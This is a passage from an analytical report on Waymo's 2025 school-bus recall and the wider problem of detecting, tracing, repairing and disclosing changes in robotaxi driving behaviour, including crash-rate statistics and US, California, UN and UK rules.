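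The recall report does not name Waymo's programme of more assertive driving as the cause. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor, offered another explanation in The Verge Today's *Waymo school bus austin safety robotaxi*. She saw "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture", and suspected that robotaxi companies were moving to end-to-end learning, in which a single model turns sensor data into driving decisions. This is conjecture, since a new prediction method could be part of such a move but could equally be an ordinary upgrade of one component.

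### Eight weeks from the first event to the full repair

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release that contained the defect |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the defect |
| October | Engineers analyse a rise in the rate of illegal passes, identify the behaviour and write a fix |
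| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to deploy the fix as a hotfix |
| 5 to 17 November | The hotfix reaches all affected vehicles in stages |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the recall report |

Waymo's monitoring found the event of 22 September, three days before the first citation. Engineers only later recognised it as the first of a series. A single early departure could have had many causes.

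The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, and Waymo knew of no collisions related to the defect. Every affected car had received the hotfix two weeks before the recall decision, so the decision did not change how the cars drove.

### Illegal passes after the hotfix

The school district in Austin, Texas, could check the repair itself. All 519 of its buses have cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By 20 November the district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymos since the start of the school year. KSL's *Probe reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times* reported that five of them happened in November after Waymo said it had updated the software.

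Those five passes are weak evidence that the hotfix failed. Waymo began installing it on 5 November, the same day it told the district, and didn't finish until 17 November, so some or all of the passes may have involved cars that still had the old software.

Passes after 17 November are harder to explain. School Transportation News put the district's total at 24 by mid-January, while Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gave 23. Four or five more passes therefore came to light after the letter of 20 November, by which time every affected car had the new software. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed the test.

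These counts don't clearly show whether the hotfix made illegal passes rarer. There were 19 passes in the first 13 weeks or so of the school year, about 1.5 a week, and five in the next eight weeks, about 0.6 a week. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, there would be about a 6% chance of five or fewer of the 24 passes falling in the later period, which is weak evidence of an improvement. But the later period included Thanksgiving and the winter holidays. If it contained only about five weeks of school, the later rate rises to one pass a week and the probability to about 31%. Neither calculation accounts for changes in the number of Waymos in Austin or for the weeks before mid-September, when few cars had the defective release.

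### One symptom, several causes

The best-documented later pass had a different history from the one in the recall report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations, published preliminary findings on that pass in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo met a school bus that was loading children on the other side of an undivided road in Austin. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus was flashing its red lights and had both stop arms out. The Waymo drove on and the car behind it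 followed, without a crash.

In this case, a remote assistant had wrongly told the car that no signals were active. To the children on the kerb, the result would have looked just like the previous autumn's defect, with a robotaxi stopping and then leaving too soon. A hotfix that stops the car from making way for priority vehicles would not necessarily prevent an error with this cause. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It may also examine why the car was unsure, what the remote assistant could see, and whether the software should accept such an answer while a stop arm is in view.

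Other passes look different from outside. The table sets out four patterns. The causes in the last two rows are possibilities, not findings.

| What a witness sees | Cause | What the car's log would show |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops or slows, then drives on | The software calculated that it was impeding a priority vehicle (recall report) | That calculation, just before the car moved |
| The car stops, then drives on | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer (12 January 2026) | The question, the reply and their times |
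| The car never stops | Possibly a failure to recognise the bus or its signals | No school bus, or no active signals, in the perception data |
| The car comes out of a side street and drives round the front of the bus | Possibly a stop arm hidden on the far side of the bus | What the sensors could see from the side street |

Hafezizadeh said that some Waymos passed without stopping, which does not fit the recall report's description of cars that were "stopped or stopping". The last row describes an Atlanta incident that led NHTSA to open its first investigation on 17 October 2025. That car stopped at first, then steered round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the side with the stop arm.

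A repair is hard to judge when the problem has more than one cause. In a hypothetical example, the priority-vehicle feature causes 24 of every 30 illegal passes, and wrong answers from remote staff cause the other six. Fully fixing the feature would cut illegal passes by 80%, but bus cameras would still record some cars stopping and then driving on. Someone who saw only those videos might conclude that the repair had failed completely.

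### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a remedy was adequate. According to the filing, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date", which was 17 November 2025. The agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

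Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential and notes that opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

The majority shows that illegal passes continued after the remedy, but not that they became more frequent. The defective release was in wide use for about two months before the remedy was complete, whereas the query opened almost a year later. The table uses invented figures to show two ways that 50 of 80 incidents could come after a repair.

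| Period | Illegal passes | Encounters with stopped school buses | Passes per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 30 | 40,000 | 7.5 |
| After it, if the cars met many buses | 50 | 200,000 | 2.5 |
| After it, if they met fewer | 50 | 60,000 | 8.3 |

The repair removed two thirds of the problem in the second row and had no effect in the third, yet in both rows 62.5% of the incidents came after the repair. Only the number of encounters distinguishes the two cases. Publicity can distort the comparison further by prompting more reports.

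In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, dated 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. A complete answer would let NHTSA staff calculate an incident rate for every version, but no such rate appears to be public.

Waymo replied to the query that it had made "significant improvements" to its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This would be strong evidence of progress if Austin's cameras were still recording Waymos and the district was still issuing citations as before. March to early November includes roughly 20 school weeks, and at the winter's rate of about one pass a week, going that long without any would be almost impossible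 by chance.

However, a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. The Austin district had documented at least 19 violations, but NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from the district, and Bot Mutiny could not explain the difference. Waymo's statement and NHTSA's can also both be true, because the cars may have kept passing buses through the winter and improved in the spring after further changes. In that case, the November hotfix was not enough on its own.

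### Old behaviour or new?

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman asked whether Waymo's cars had been passing school buses all along or had only begun in autumn 2025. If the behaviour was old, Waymo had either failed to notice it or failed to act until the public complained. If it was new, a worse version had passed validation, and millions of safe miles on earlier software had not predicted how the new software would behave around school buses.

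Waymo says the behaviour in the recall report was new. The feature for priority vehicles already existed, but the early departures "only manifested" with the August release. Koopman's second criticism therefore applies. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, a month before the release, so none of those miles tested the combination that failed. They are still useful evidence about behaviour the release did not change.

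Waymo's answer may not explain every illegal pass. Blad reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. If any of those took place before the summer holidays, the August release cannot have caused them.

Waymo's later recall over freeway construction zones covers software from 17 March 2022 to 19 May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The school-bus recall covers only releases from 20 August to 5 November 2025. The longer range suggests a weakness that had been present for years, rather than one introduced by a recent update, and that came to light when the cars drove more on freeways. Searching for the release that introduced such a fault would not help engineers, and reinstalling an older version would not remove it.

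### From an alarm to a component

The school-bus case suggests an order of steps for tracing and repairing other unintended changes, including harmless ones such as a car that has begun to wait too long at four-way stops. Engineers first confirm that the behaviour changed and that the alarm was not caused by new logging, a new definition of the event or a change in exposure, meaning how often the cars encounter the situation. Exposure mattered here because Waymo released the software just as American schools were reopening, which put more school buses on the road. Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in rates, which accounts for the extra buses if they divided the number of events by the number of encounters.

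The next step is to estimate when the change began, which is earlier than the alarm. On a cumulative-sum chart, a simple estimate of the start is the day after the score was last zero. In the previous section's worked example, the alarm came on day 11 and the score was last zero on day 4, so this method correctly dates the change to day 5.

A change in driving style that starts near a software release may not have been caused by it, since a new map or school term can start in the same week. A staged rollout allows a better test. Suppose half the fleet updates on 1 September and the other half on 15 September. If each half changes its behaviour on its own update day, the release is almost certainly the cause. If both change on 8 September, engineers should look for something that affected all the cars at once, such as a new map or new instructions to remote staff.

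Once they suspect a release, engineers can rerun the recorded events in simulation with the old version and the new one. The school-bus defect suits this method because the bus and the car are both stopped, so the simulation matches the recording until the car moves. Engineers should also rerun ordinary encounters in which the car waited correctly, to find out how often the new version fails. If the old version makes the same mistakes in the same recordings, the fault is older than the release.

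A release contains many changes, so the next step is to find which one caused the problem. Engineers can do this by building versions that differ in a single component. The table shows how such a test would look for the school-bus defect. The first two rows follow Waymo's account, the third is an inference from it, and the last describes the hotfix.

| Prediction method | Priority-vehicle feature | At a stopped school bus |
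|---|---|---|
| Old | On | Waits |
| New | On | Sometimes drives on |
| New | Off | Should wait |
| New | On, but ranked below the duty to stay stopped | Should wait |

Neither component would have caused the defect alone. Waymo's hotfix changed the ranking, so that making way for another vehicle no longer outranks staying put for a school bus. Unlike restoring the old predictions, this should still work if a future release miscalculates in some new way. But the recall report does not say that Waymo also corrected the predictions. If Waymo did not, the predictions could still make a car move off wrongly where no school bus is involved.

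Swapping components is harder when engineers have trained them together. Li and colleagues found in their simulator that a policy can fail simply because a replacement perception model encodes its signals differently, so a bad result after a swap may be unrelated to the original fault. Engineers can instead rebuild the release without some of its changes. If one of 16 changes is responsible, they can find it in four rounds by halving the number of possible causes each time. This search can mislead them when two changes cause a fault only in combination, and each round may require training a large network again.

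Tracing and repairing an unintended change requires detailed logs. NHTSA's request to Waymo is a useful guide to what to keep: video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users, the exact time of any request to remote staff, and a dated list of relevant design changes with the version before and after each one.

### Rollback, hotfix or restriction

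Engineers can reinstall the previous software version (a rollback), issue a hotfix, or keep the cars out of situations where they fail (a restriction).

A rollback needs no new code, and engineers can start one before they understand the cause. It also removes everything else in the release, which may include safety improvements, and the old version may not work with newer maps or hardware. A hotfix keeps the rest of the release but takes time to write and test, and it can introduce new faults. Waymo finished installing its hotfix 18 days after deciding on it. The recall report has no information on whether the company considered a rollback.

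Restriction can be the fastest of the three. The Austin district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had stopped or planned to. Waymo declined. Koopman suggested milder options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to route cars away from school buses.

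Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its recent fixes enough to improve safety. The company also claimed that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objected that Waymo was choosing to keep putting children in avoidable danger after at least two failed fixes. He roughly estimated that the cars' record on school-bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

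Austin's cameras offer a way to test the two claims because they film all vehicles. Hafezizadeh said they now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymos accounted for 24 over a similar period, or one in 146. Waymo's cars therefore did better than other drivers only if they made up more than one in 146 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Neither side appears to have published that share. Even if Waymo's cars did better, that would not settle whether to restrict them, since a company can suspend its whole fleet for a few hours a day, which a city cannot do with its human drivers.

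Waymo limited freeway driving in April 2026 after six events in Phoenix in which its cars drove past signs announcing planned ramp closures and into freeway construction zones. It lifted the limits after improving how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The next day it restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes.

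The second repair made the software better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. It also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. This repair was also incomplete, because three more Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone in November.

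Waymo could give up freeways more easily than mornings and afternoons. A robotaxi can usually reach the same address on city streets, only more slowly, but the hours Austin wanted Waymo to give up include both rush hours. This may help explain why Waymo treated the two defects differently, although it has not said so.

### Checking the repair

A repair has worked when the failure rate per encounter falls and stays down. Rerunning the original events is necessary but not sufficient, because engineers wrote the fix with those events in mind. Staged tests are usually too small. If a car fails once in 1,000 encounters, a test with 100 encounters will show no failures about 90% of the time. So the December session in Austin could not have shown that the defect was gone. Waymo described the session as a way to collect data on light patterns, and a parking lot full of buses is well suited to that.

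Driving on the road provides larger numbers. If p is the chance of a failure in one encounter with a school bus, the chance of seeing none in N encounters is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/p. To be reasonably confident that fewer than one encounter in 10,000 ends in an illegal pass, engineers need about 30,000 encounters without one. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January 2026 that its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. At a hypothetical 5,000 encounters a week, the check would take six weeks of term time.

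Engineers should run that count separately for each cause. If departures caused by the priority-vehicle feature fall to zero while mistakes by remote staff continue, the hotfix has worked, but the staff mistakes need a separate fix. Engineers should also look for side effects, such as cars that stay stopped after the bus retracts its stop arm or that block an ambulance behind them.

### A deliberate style that became a defect

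The cause of Tesla's rolling stops was already known, because Tesla had programmed them. In October 2020 the company gave some drivers using the test version of Full Self-Driving a feature that let the car roll slowly through an all-way stop without halting. According to Tesla's early 2022 recall report (22V-037), the car could do this only if it was travelling below 5.6 mph on roads with limits of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

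Failing to stop breaks traffic law and, in NHTSA's view, can raise the risk of a crash. Many human drivers do the same at an empty junction, however, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature. After two meetings with the agency in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature with an update. The software had worked as intended for more than a year, so comparing each release with the previous one would have raised no alarm after the feature first appeared.

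The second recall, 23V-085 of February 2023, covered 362,758 vehicles and was less clear-cut. Tesla listed four situations in which the system might break traffic law or drive without enough care. They involved how long the car stayed still at certain stop signs when nobody else was at the junction, lights that had been yellow for some time, changes in the speed limit, and driving straight on from turn-only lanes. NHTSA had asked for the recall, and Tesla agreed to update the software although it disagreed with the agency's analysis.

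Switching off a programmed feature is a simple repair, and anyone can check it by watching whether the cars come to a complete stop. Whether a stop is too short is a matter of degree, so a company that wants to avoid a recall over short stops has to set a minimum stop time. It then has to measure the stops in every later release, because a learned policy's stops can become shorter again without anyone intending it.

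## What people outside the company can measure

Comparing software versions, monitoring the fleet and tracing faults all require logs that only the company holds. Researchers, cities and regulators have to use other records, most of which do not identify the software a car was running.

| Source | What it records | How often | Software version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | Crashes shortly after or during automated driving | After each reportable crash | Companies can keep it confidential |
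| California reports on passenger services | Mileage, and cars that got stuck | Every quarter | Only if the state asks about an incident |
| Police notices and citations | Alleged traffic violations | When an officer issues one | No |
| Fixed or bus-mounted cameras | How every passing vehicle moves | Continuously or at chosen hours | No |
| A phone on repeated rides | Acceleration and jerk | Every ride | Not for robotaxis |
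| Owners' logs of Tesla interventions | Takeovers and miles | Every drive | Yes |

### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance. A crash counts if the system was in use at impact or within the 30 seconds before it (NHTSA, 2021), so a company can't leave out a crash because the driver took control a second before impact.

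NHTSA's *SGO-2021-01 Data Element Definitions* lists a field for the software version and another for marking the version as confidential. Under the original rule, companies could claim confidentiality for the version, for whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and for the written account of the crash, according to *NHTSA Issues Standing General Order Requiring Incident Reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021) by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Outsiders can therefore count crashes by software version only if the company leaves the version public.

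The crash-reporting rules also changed in June 2025, the same month in which William Riggs described more assertive Waymos in San Francisco. Before then, robotaxi companies had to report any crash with property damage. From 16 June, they had to report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage, involved a single vehicle, or involved their car striking something, according to Waymo (2025). A fall in reported minor crashes after that summer may therefore come from the new rule. The change doesn't affect reports of injuries and airbag deployments.

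Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that the amended order dropped some reports and did little about companies that fail to report crashes. A more basic problem is that companies must report crashes but not miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for most of them, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

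### California's reports and police notices

California adopted revised rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a robotaxi company must report each car's mileage to the DMV every quarter. It must also report every time a car gets stuck, including where, for how long and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Outsiders with both reports could calculate stoppages per mile, which might reveal more timid driving. However, the rules do not require the DMV to publish the reports.

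California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists hard braking among the new safety measures. The monthly braking reports in the DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* could help track driving style, but they cover only cars that a company is testing. A company that wants to carry passengers submits the previous year's braking events with its first application and then has no regular duty to report them.

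The definition also excludes most uncomfortable braking. Braking counts only if the car slows by at least 3 m/s, with a deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The 5 m/s² threshold is more than twice the deceleration that participants in the Delft comfort experiment called "very bad". A robotaxi could therefore start braking noticeably harder at every red light without producing a reportable event.

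Since 1 July 2026, California police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for a traffic violation. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as dangerous. The notice gives the time, place, licence plate and alleged violation. An officer who saw something like the illegal U-turn in San Bruno could now create an official record of it. But the number of notices will depend on where officers patrol and how much attention they pay to robotaxis, so a rise would be weak evidence that the cars had changed.

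### Cameras, phones and owners' logs

Cameras can record events that nobody chooses to report, and they also film human drivers, as Austin's school-bus cameras do. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a study of two periods by comparing helicopter footage from 2023 with Waymo's older clips. Cameras are less useful for Tesla's supervised system, because an observer on the pavement usually can't tell whether the car or its owner is steering.

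A passenger can measure braking by riding the same route repeatedly and recording each ride with a phone's accelerometer. If the hardest deceleration at planned stops had a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s² (an invented figure), the passenger would need about 140 stops in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 m/s², with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The phone also has to sit at the same angle each time. If it tips forward or back by one degree, gravity adds or removes about 0.17 m/s², which is more than that shift.

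Tesla owners' logs are the only source in the table that routinely records the software version. Their main weakness is small samples. The average Electrek reported for version 14 was based on about six critical disengagements. Owners also decide when to take over, and may intervene less as they get used to a version.

No published study appears to have used any of these sources to compare one robotaxi release with another.

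### Waymo's crash comparison

On 24 September 2026, Waymo announced results for more than 270 million driverless miles, driven in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. It calculated that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table compares these results with those from the two previous editions. Waymo published the December figures, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes those for March.

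| Data up to | Driverless miles | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| March 2026 | Over 220 million | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% | 82% | 82% |

Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing its crashes in the federal reports by its driverless mileage. It bases the human rate on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its own cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used human benchmarks in the same way in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles and splits the crashes into eleven types.

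Anyone who repeats the calculation has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one vehicle to Waymo's count. Across the United States in 2022, human drivers had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo with the lower figure would make its crash rate relative to human drivers look about 1.7 times as high as it should.

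The correction for unreported crashes has a large effect. Waymo's injury rate is 0.67 per million miles, against a corrected human rate of 3.77. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, the reduction would be 74%, and the estimated number of injury crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 510. Leaving it out would be unfair to Waymo, whose own count includes injuries that nobody reported to the police. But the correction is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. Waymo is therefore too confident when it announces that "at least 841 people" avoided injury, because 841 is an estimate, not a minimum.

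Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo partly answers this by citing an insurance study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with the company. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. IIHS considers direct comparisons difficult even with Waymo's mileage, but agrees in its headline that the cars crash less often than people.

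### How a cumulative figure hides a change

All of these results are totals since Waymo's driverless service began, so years of earlier driving dilute any recent change. For example, a hypothetical fleet drives 100 million miles at 0.8 crashes per million, then 20 million miles at 1.2. It has 80 crashes in the first period and 24 in the second, or 104 in 120 million miles. The total rate is 0.87 per million, only 8% above the first period's rate, although the rate in the second period was 50% higher.

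A recent change moves the total by the size of the change multiplied by the recent share of the miles, so a 50% rise over the latest sixth of the miles raises the total by about 8%. Waymo drove about 19% of its 271.3 million miles in the latest quarter, so a 50% rise confined to that quarter would raise its total by about 9%. If the fleet stopped growing, each new quarter would affect the total less.

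### Crash rates for early 2026

Readers can calculate crash rates for separate periods from Waymo's published data, although Waymo does not. Multiplying each city's crash rate by its mileage gives the number of crashes, and subtracting the December totals from the June totals gives the figures for the first half of 2026. The table shows the results for the four areas in both editions: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Austin. Rates per million miles are in brackets.

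| | Up to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 92.0 million |
| Injury crashes | 122 (0.71) | 54 (0.59) |
| Airbag crashes | 48 (0.28) | 30 (0.33) |
| Serious-injury crashes | 3 (0.02) | 0 |

The injury rate fell by 18% and the airbag rate rose by 16%, but chance could easily explain both. The true change in the airbag rate could be anywhere from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about 80%. The serious-injury figure is also uncertain, because at the earlier rate six months would pass without such a crash about one time in five, and because Waymo leaves a case out until it obtains the police report.

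The share of miles driven in Los Angeles, which has the highest injury rate of the four cities, also grew from 22% to 32%. With the old mix of cities, the injury rate for early 2026 would have been 0.56, so the shift towards Los Angeles hid a small part of the fall.

Researchers can also calculate crash rates by quarter, because Waymo's release notes link to the files behind past editions, including the miles driven in each city. Taking all the crashes from the newest list is safest, because Waymo has changed its methods over time. In October 2024, for example, it revised how it identifies injury crashes. Each quarterly rate would still cover several software releases.

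### Why crash rates can miss a change in style

A robotaxi can take shorter gaps or pass closer to cyclists for months without hitting anyone, so crash counts can miss the change. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also counts only crashes in which something touched its car. If a Waymo pulled out assertively and made another driver swerve into a parked van, the company might have to report the crash to NHTSA, but the comparison would exclude it. Waymo leaves these crashes out because police data don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash, so including them would be unfair to Waymo. That is reasonable for a comparison with human drivers, but it removes some of the crashes that assertive driving might cause.

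The total number of crashes could also stay flat even if the cars drove quite differently, because the effects can cancel out. A more assertive car may be rear-ended less often but have more crashes in which it goes first and another driver doesn't stop.

Breaking the crashes down by type helps a little. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes up to June 2026, 88 were front-to-rear. Waymo had 48% fewer of these than human drivers would have had, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Assertive driving might reduce front-to-rear crashes. Their rate was 0.33 per million miles up to December 2025 and 0.31 in the miles added since, which include Atlanta. Those numbers are compatible with a true change of 40% in either direction. The published table also combines crashes in which a Waymo was hit from behind with those in which it hit the car ahead.

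### A small study at one junction

A university or city could learn more about driving style from one camera than from the crash data. The camera should overlook a busy crosswalk where many robotaxis turn, and film at the same hours each month. A suitable measure is how long a car waits after a pedestrian clears its lane, because this matches what Riggs and Marc Schreiber described and an analyst can time human drivers the same way.

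The human drivers serve as a comparison group, like the one in a rider panel. In an invented example, the Waymos' average delay falls from 1.2 to 0.8 seconds over several months, while the human drivers' falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The best estimate of the Waymos' own change is then a drop of 0.3 seconds.

Suppose delays have a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds in both groups (also invented). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 seconds and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team needs about 140 encounters with Waymos and 560 with human drivers in each month it compares. If four Waymos an hour stop there for a pedestrian, the team needs to film for 35 hours each month, or about two hours on each of 18 weekdays.

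The details of the filming and timing matter as much as the numbers:

- The team should write down when a pedestrian counts as clear of the lane before it measures anything. Analysts should time the clips without knowing the month, although they will be able to see which cars are Waymos.
- The camera must stay in the same place. If someone knocks it, the team can use painted lines on the road to check that positions still match.
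- The team should leave out robotaxis with a person in the driver's seat, and record the vehicle model. Waymo began autonomous driving in a new model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, in 2026, with a specialist on board.
- The team should compare each month with the same early period, which serves as its fixed reference.

A staged rollout makes the change harder to find. If only half of the Waymos have the new software, the average shifts by 0.15 seconds instead of 0.3, and the team needs four times as many encounters. Waiting a month or two may be easier than filming for longer.

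The result would apply only to one junction and one manoeuvre. The team could not identify the cause, because it wouldn't know the software version or whether a car was waiting for remote assistance. But a city that found a clear change could report it to a regulator with the power to request that information.

### What companies must disclose

In the United States, no general federal rule requires a company to announce that its cars drive differently. A company must disclose a change in driving style only if it is connected with a safety defect, as when Waymo disclosed a new prediction method in its school-bus recall. The crash-reporting order covers crashes, although NHTSA can also investigate other incidents. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the agency sought approval to resume collecting these crash reports for three years, with modifications.

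California requires a company to get approval before making certain changes, including adding a new type of road, area or vehicle model, changing its operating hours, or raising the top speed by more than 15 mph. Driving style is not on the list, so a company could make its cars take much shorter gaps in traffic without applying.

After a possible traffic violation or a credible report of an incident, including one from the public, the California DMV can ask the company for the software version, video and a list of similar incidents. Reporting to the DMV is probably the best route for an outsider with good evidence. These rules don't cover Tesla's supervised system, because California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes driver assistance.

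UN Regulation No. 156, which the United States does not apply, is stricter about updates. It requires manufacturers to keep records of software versions and to check whether an update affects anything that regulators approved. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority. Vehicle users must also be able to find out what an update is for and which functions it changes. A noticeable change in driving style might count as a changed function, but a small one could be described as a general improvement. For a robotaxi, the notice would presumably go to the fleet operator, not the passenger.

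UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, sets minimum following distances, so a manufacturer could not program its cars to follow more closely than that. A change that stays within the limits need not become public.

The European Union applies the update rules when it approves new vehicles. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. Manufacturers would have to tell regulators about a change in driving style if it affected safety or an approved function, but they would not have to tell the public merely because passengers could feel it. These rules matter for Waymo because it plans to operate in Munich as well as London.

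In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to demand safety information from companies and makes it an offence to withhold or falsify some of it. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot services under permits before then. The Act does not specifically require companies to announce a change in driving style, although the conditions of a permit could.
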